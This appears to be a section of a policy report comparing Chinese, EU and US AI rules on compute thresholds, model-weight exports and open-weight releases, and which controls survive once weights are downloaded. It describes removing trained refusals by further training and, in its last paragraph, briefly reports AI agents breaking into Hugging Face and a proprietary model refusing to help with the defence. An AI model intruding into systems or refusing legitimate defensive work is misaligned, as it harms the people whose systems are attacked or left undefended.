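China's rules on public AI services do not depend on the size of a training run. A company must file when it opens a chatbot to the public, whether the model took 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP to train. The May 2026 policy sorts agents by where people use them. These rules may stay relevant longer than the EU threshold as developers rely less on large pretraining runs.

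A draft standard that TC260 proposed in July 2026 takes a similar approach. It grades AI applications by their setting, the type of task (such as generating content or controlling equipment) and the system's ability and autonomy. The grade has five levels, based on how likely harm is and how severe it could be, and the strictest applicable level prevails. China Briefing's account of the draft mentions no compute figure. The travel chatbot and the travel agent could well receive different grades, since one generates content and the other acts. The standard would be a recommended one, and TC260 was still collecting comments. China Briefing gives the comment deadline as September 2027, which may be an error for 2026, since the committee usually allows about 60 days.

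That conclusion is too generous to the Chinese triggers, which predate the change they supposedly suit. The CAC wrote the main ones between 2021 and 2023, when large pretraining runs were the dominant method. It chose public release as the trigger because it worried about what the public would read, so any advantage now is largely accidental.

The triggers also leave out models that companies use only in-house. Because they lead to tests before launch, they could miss an ability that appears later, when a developer adds tools or lets the model reason for longer. A rule that doesn't measure pretraining avoids one outdated measure, but regulators then need another way to detect that a model has become dangerous. China's content tests don't provide one, and the proposed grading of "intelligence capabilities" would do so only if TC260 turned it into something testers can measure.

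The change is also less complete than Caputo suggested in early 2025. He relied partly on press reports that the largest runs had disappointed their developers, and on an estimate that the world holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, roughly 20 times what a leading model used. Chinese companies have since released models with trillions of parameters. Later training and run-time compute now seem to add to a model's ability alongside large pretraining runs, so a training-compute threshold still measures one source of that ability.

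### Where the contrast blurs

The World Internet Conference assessment comes close to stating the Chinese position explicitly. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI by its capabilities, "without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute". In their account, the boundary also depends on a system's tools, permissions and operating environment, so connecting a model to a bank account could help to make it frontier AI. The definition suits an annual survey better than a law, because developers could not tell from it whether they had any duties. The assessment also acknowledges that frontier systems usually rest on models trained with large amounts of compute.

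Some Chinese scholars have wanted compute to trigger scrutiny. Belfield lists a draft AI law for China among the instruments that explicitly tie scrutiny to compute. One draft that fits this description is *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which a group of law professors and a CAICT engineer circulated in March 2024. Its Article 50 creates a category of "critical AI" that includes foundation models above "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use, but it gives no numbers. The category also covers AI in critical infrastructure and AI that greatly affects a person's life, freedom or dignity, whatever the model's size.

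Providers of critical AI would have to register within seven working days of being told that they qualify, and assess the system's risks every year. They would also have to give users a way to supervise the system and keep an emergency plan under which they could interrupt it. Compute would help determine which providers are covered, and some of their duties would concern design. This would fill part of the gap in both approaches, but the draft is a proposal by scholars, not a law. Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting, is also listed as a contributor to the World Internet Conference assessment, which does not use thresholds, so Chinese experts may not have a settled view.

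No binding Chinese rule appears to set duties by compute or parameter count. The 2023 measures contain no minimum model size, even though the filing is informally called "large model filing". China does set thresholds by number of users, and companion services that reach certain user counts must undergo a security assessment. Conventus Law considers this filing comparable in practice to a licence. A small model with a popular character could reach those user counts even if its training compute were far below a compute threshold.

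This could change. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan covers computing power and describes future AI legislation in more detail than Chinese authorities had before, according to the South China Morning Post. But a law on computing power would not necessarily set a threshold, since the scholars' draft treats computing power mostly as a resource for the state to build, share and allocate.

The EU regulates design as well as compute. The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to record events automatically and to let a person oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Their design must also help overseers notice when they are trusting the output too readily, a problem close to approval fatigue. These duties depend on use and cover AI that scores loan applicants, selects job candidates or helps run critical infrastructure, much as China's policy reserves its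 stricter tier for sensitive sectors.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties and August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so European companies faced the compute threshold before the design rules.

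Travel booking isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so an agent that pays for flights would probably be exempt from these design duties too. The Commission's one other route is to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, using criteria in the Act's annex that include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. A model's access to tools could therefore help bring it under the same duties as a much larger model, but the designation would still fall on the developer and would not limit the agent's payments.

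## Model weights: export rules and China's open-weight policy

A compute threshold applies while a developer is training a model, whereas rules on model weights apply to the file that training produces. These rules can require the developer to protect the file from theft. They can also restrict sending it abroad or publishing it.

The weights are the expensive part of a model. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, says in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a model's design is often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, while training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips. Copying the trained weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer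 in a little over six hours.

For the same reason, nobody can undo publication, so a rule on publication has to take effect before the weights are uploaded. If a developer takes down the download page, other copies stay online. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Graham Webster notes that no one can limit how a released model runs on someone else's server. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that neither the developer nor the regulator can see where modified copies have gone.

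Guarding a model's weights doesn't stop other developers from copying some of its abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. They need only access to the service. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its design. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) rejected the US accusations and said distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026).

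### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first US export controls on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion rule, which also limited chip exports. BIS created a new control category, 4E091, for closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, except to recipients based in 18 allied countries. Officials would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security.

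To cover less direct routes, BIS also extended the controls to some weights produced outside the United States, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. It also warned American cloud companies that foreign firms' US subsidiaries might train a model on rented servers and then take the weights.

Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that BIS did not control weights that were freely available to the public. This is sensible for files that anyone can already download, but oddly, a developer above the threshold that needed a licence to send its weights to a hospital in Brazil could avoid the requirement by publishing them. The gap probably mattered little in 2025, because the leading American developers had commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

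The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. It told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, but Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that none had appeared. The weight controls were therefore never tested in practice.

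### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department used its export powers on AI models again in 2026, this time to restrict access to a service. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the department barred every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States (Hogue-Spears, 2026, *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days. Mythos 5 returned first, for approved American organisations, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

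Anthropic runs both models on servers it controls, and users never receive the weights. The order was unusual even for a restriction on a service. According to *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, the department had advised in 2009 that supplying computing power without transferring controlled software was not an export, and BIS had left model APIs outside the Diffusion rule. The government has not published its letter to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same reasoning would apply to other companies.

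The order was enforceable because one company could switch off all access. If Beijing had sent a similar order to Moonshot after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the company could have closed its own service, but every downloaded copy would have kept running. The order also affected far more people than it named because Anthropic had no nationality check. With such a check, Anthropic could have blocked only foreign users.

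Cheung and Wang write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. This is fair for published weights, but the June order suggests it is not true of unpublished ones. A department that can stop foreigners from using a hosted model could probably also try to stop the company from sending them the weights.

### Why China supports open weights

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and in blind tests by developers it beat every rival at coding web pages and app interfaces. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day early. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be open. Cheung and Wang attribute China's open-weight policy to four benefits for the state.

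China has much less computing power than the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 percent of American compute and was two years behind as a result. Publishing a model lets outside developers improve it on their own hardware. When Moonshot ran short of capacity in July and stopped selling subscriptions, publishing the weights also gave others a way to run K3 without the company's servers.

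Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to a published model without waiting for its developer. Graylin and colleagues report that several chipmakers at the July conference in Shanghai exhibited chip clusters labelled as tested or ready for leading Chinese models. K3 is a weaker example because Moonshot relies heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). K3's open weights do more to help domestic chips run the model than to help them train its successor.

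State bodies that hold the weights can run a model offline. Cheung and Wang argue that the government, the financial sector and the military can then test it and train it further on classified data, and that no supplier can cut off their access. This explains why the state wants copies of the weights, but not why it wants them published, since a ministry could get a private copy from a Chinese company by contract.

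Finally, open models give China influence abroad. Downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects recipient countries to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that accompany the models. This is doubtful for rules on system design, because a developer in Jakarta who downloads K3 receives no approval steps, logs or identity code with it and can build an agent without them.

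Companies also have their own reasons for opening or closing their models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that DeepSeek's success changed his company's mind about closed models, and that American customers would not trust a Chinese API. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back some of its best models. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that state support has played a substantial role in the success of open models, but that this support is not guaranteed to continue.

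A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights adds little danger, because most people lack the computing power to run the models at a scale that threatens China, and the United States already has stronger ones. That may be true of threats to a state, but smaller crimes need less hardware. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

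### A proposal for three tiers

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed a different control for each of three kinds of technology:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would go through a filing process.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
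- Developers would in principle not release core technology that bears on national security, or would release it only within a tightly controlled scope.

Chen is a scholar, and Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) stresses that the proposal has no official standing. Other Chinese academics had already called for graded regulation. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea to the public.

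Chen's categories would be hard to apply because a developer can't tell from a model whether it is "frontier" or "core". Huang Li, another Chinese researcher, suggests a list of dangers that testers could look for. Under this proposal, a developer could not publish a model if its weights would help someone work out how to make components of chemical or biological weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. The existing pre-release review does not test for either danger, so regulators would need new tests as well as a new rule.

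Reuters reported in July that MOFCOM had held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including unreleased ones. Sources said the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Moonshot published K3's weights about three weeks after the report, which suggests that the talks had not yet produced a ban.

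### The October 2026 export proposal

The main decision since then came on 16 October, when China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), ordered exporters to register any export of these technologies immediately, without waiting for the final list. In January 2025, MOFCOM had called the Biden administration's similar controls on chips and model parameters a misuse of export controls, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025).

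For large models, the draft covers weights, source code, design and training methods. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

The compute threshold matches the one in the Diffusion rule, but ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the parameter limit, but that limit could miss smaller models that are just as capable. In November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said it performed as well as models three or four times the size. If so, only the top-ten test could bring it under the controls, and the draft does not name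 a body to do the ranking.

Registration is now compulsory, so China has one binding duty that depends partly on compute and parameter count. The duty applies to exports, and the rules on domestic AI services still use neither measure as a trigger.

China treats a covered model differently depending on how it leaves the country. The table follows the ministry's answers to reporters, as reprinted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

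| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public, such as Kimi K3's | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Simplified procedures such as automatic licensing |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but may be automatic |
| API, app, online software or a lightweight version on a device | Outside the controls on model technology |

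BIS made similar exceptions in 2025 for published weights and APIs. The Chinese draft differs by requiring approval before publication. The ministry says approval would be almost immediate, so the requirement would not stop many releases, but officials would learn of each one in advance. They could also slow the process later without writing a new rule. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, likewise reads the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing can stop the outflow even though it has chosen not to.

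The draft is much more lenient towards open release than Chen's proposal, under which frontier models would undergo a security assessment. Its list of banned exports is closer to his strictest tier. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the list includes AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, models trained on China's most sensitive class of data, and high-performance agents for defence or core government systems. The draft also requires licences to export some agent technology, such as methods for planning tasks and using tools. These are parts of a system's architecture, but the rule would only restrict their export, without requiring builders to limit what an agent may do.

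On 22 October the CCTV account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. Registration collects information and is separate from an export licence, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains, so AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) overstates the news by reporting it as state approval.

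Because public technology is exempt, companies have a reason to publish large models before the list becomes final. The comment period closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December.

Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. These decisions followed official signals, but companies may also have had commercial reasons, as Alibaba did before.

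### Which controls survive a download

Neither American nor Chinese export rules determine what happens to a model after its weights are public. Most of the design controls described so far are outside the model, so someone who downloads Kimi K3 and builds an AI travel agent starts without them.

| Control | After a download | Who can still apply a similar control |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on what users type and what the model writes | Gone | Whoever hosts the copy |
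| Approval steps and spending caps in the original app | Gone | The bank or payment company |
| The developer's logs and off switch | Gone | Whoever runs the hardware |
| Refusals and habits learned in training | Present until someone removes them | Whoever trains the copy further |
| Duties on companies that offer AI to the Chinese public | Still apply | The CAC and app stores |
| Identity checks and blocks on agents | Still work where services use them | Apps, banks and registries |

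A Chinese company that opened this travel agent to the public would still have to file it, but a person using it privately or a company serving customers in Indonesia would not. The rules on deployers therefore lose most of their reach when the weights leave China.

DeepSeek filters political content both in its app and through the model's training. The company released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025. Its app could begin an answer on a forbidden subject and then delete it. The journalist Zeyi Yang reported in *WIRED* that month that this filter disappeared when the model ran on other companies' servers or on his own computer. The model still avoided some subjects or repeated the official line because of its training.

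About a month after R1's release, the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version further trained to answer questions on censored subjects. Human experts identified about 300 of these subjects, and Perplexity then trained the model with some 40,000 prompts in several languages. The company reported that, in its own tests on more than 1,000 examples, the model answered freely and reasoned as well as the original.

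The removal was not entirely secure. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's model. Their attempts to elicit censored answers from it failed, but a compressed copy gave refusals that matched the Communist Party's position. Trained behaviour can therefore outlast an attempt to remove it, though a regulator could hardly rely on that happening, since the people who compressed the model hadn't intended this effect.

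China's content standard makes developers train political limits into the weights, so every downloaded copy includes them, but it doesn't include limits on agents' permissions. A developer can train a model to ask before making a payment, and the downloaded copy will retain that training, but nothing forces the model to act on it. China's content rules therefore have more effect on its models abroad than its agent rules do, even though an outside company needed only weeks to remove most of the content rules' effect.

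The size of the largest open models restores some control over their use. At one byte per parameter, K3 needs about 20 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most people will use a copy hosted by a cloud company, which can keep logs, filter requests and close accounts. A government could place duties on hosts, although those abroad would answer to their own governments. Smaller open models fit on a single machine, so people can run them without a host.

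Reducing a model's hacking skills before release, as Tencent and Moonshot did, offers protection that does not depend on who hosts the model. It should last longer than a trained refusal, because someone who downloads the model has to train it in the missing skill rather than just get it to use one it already has. It also makes the model less useful to defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a proprietary American model refused to help with the defence, so Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 instead, according to Graylin and colleagues.
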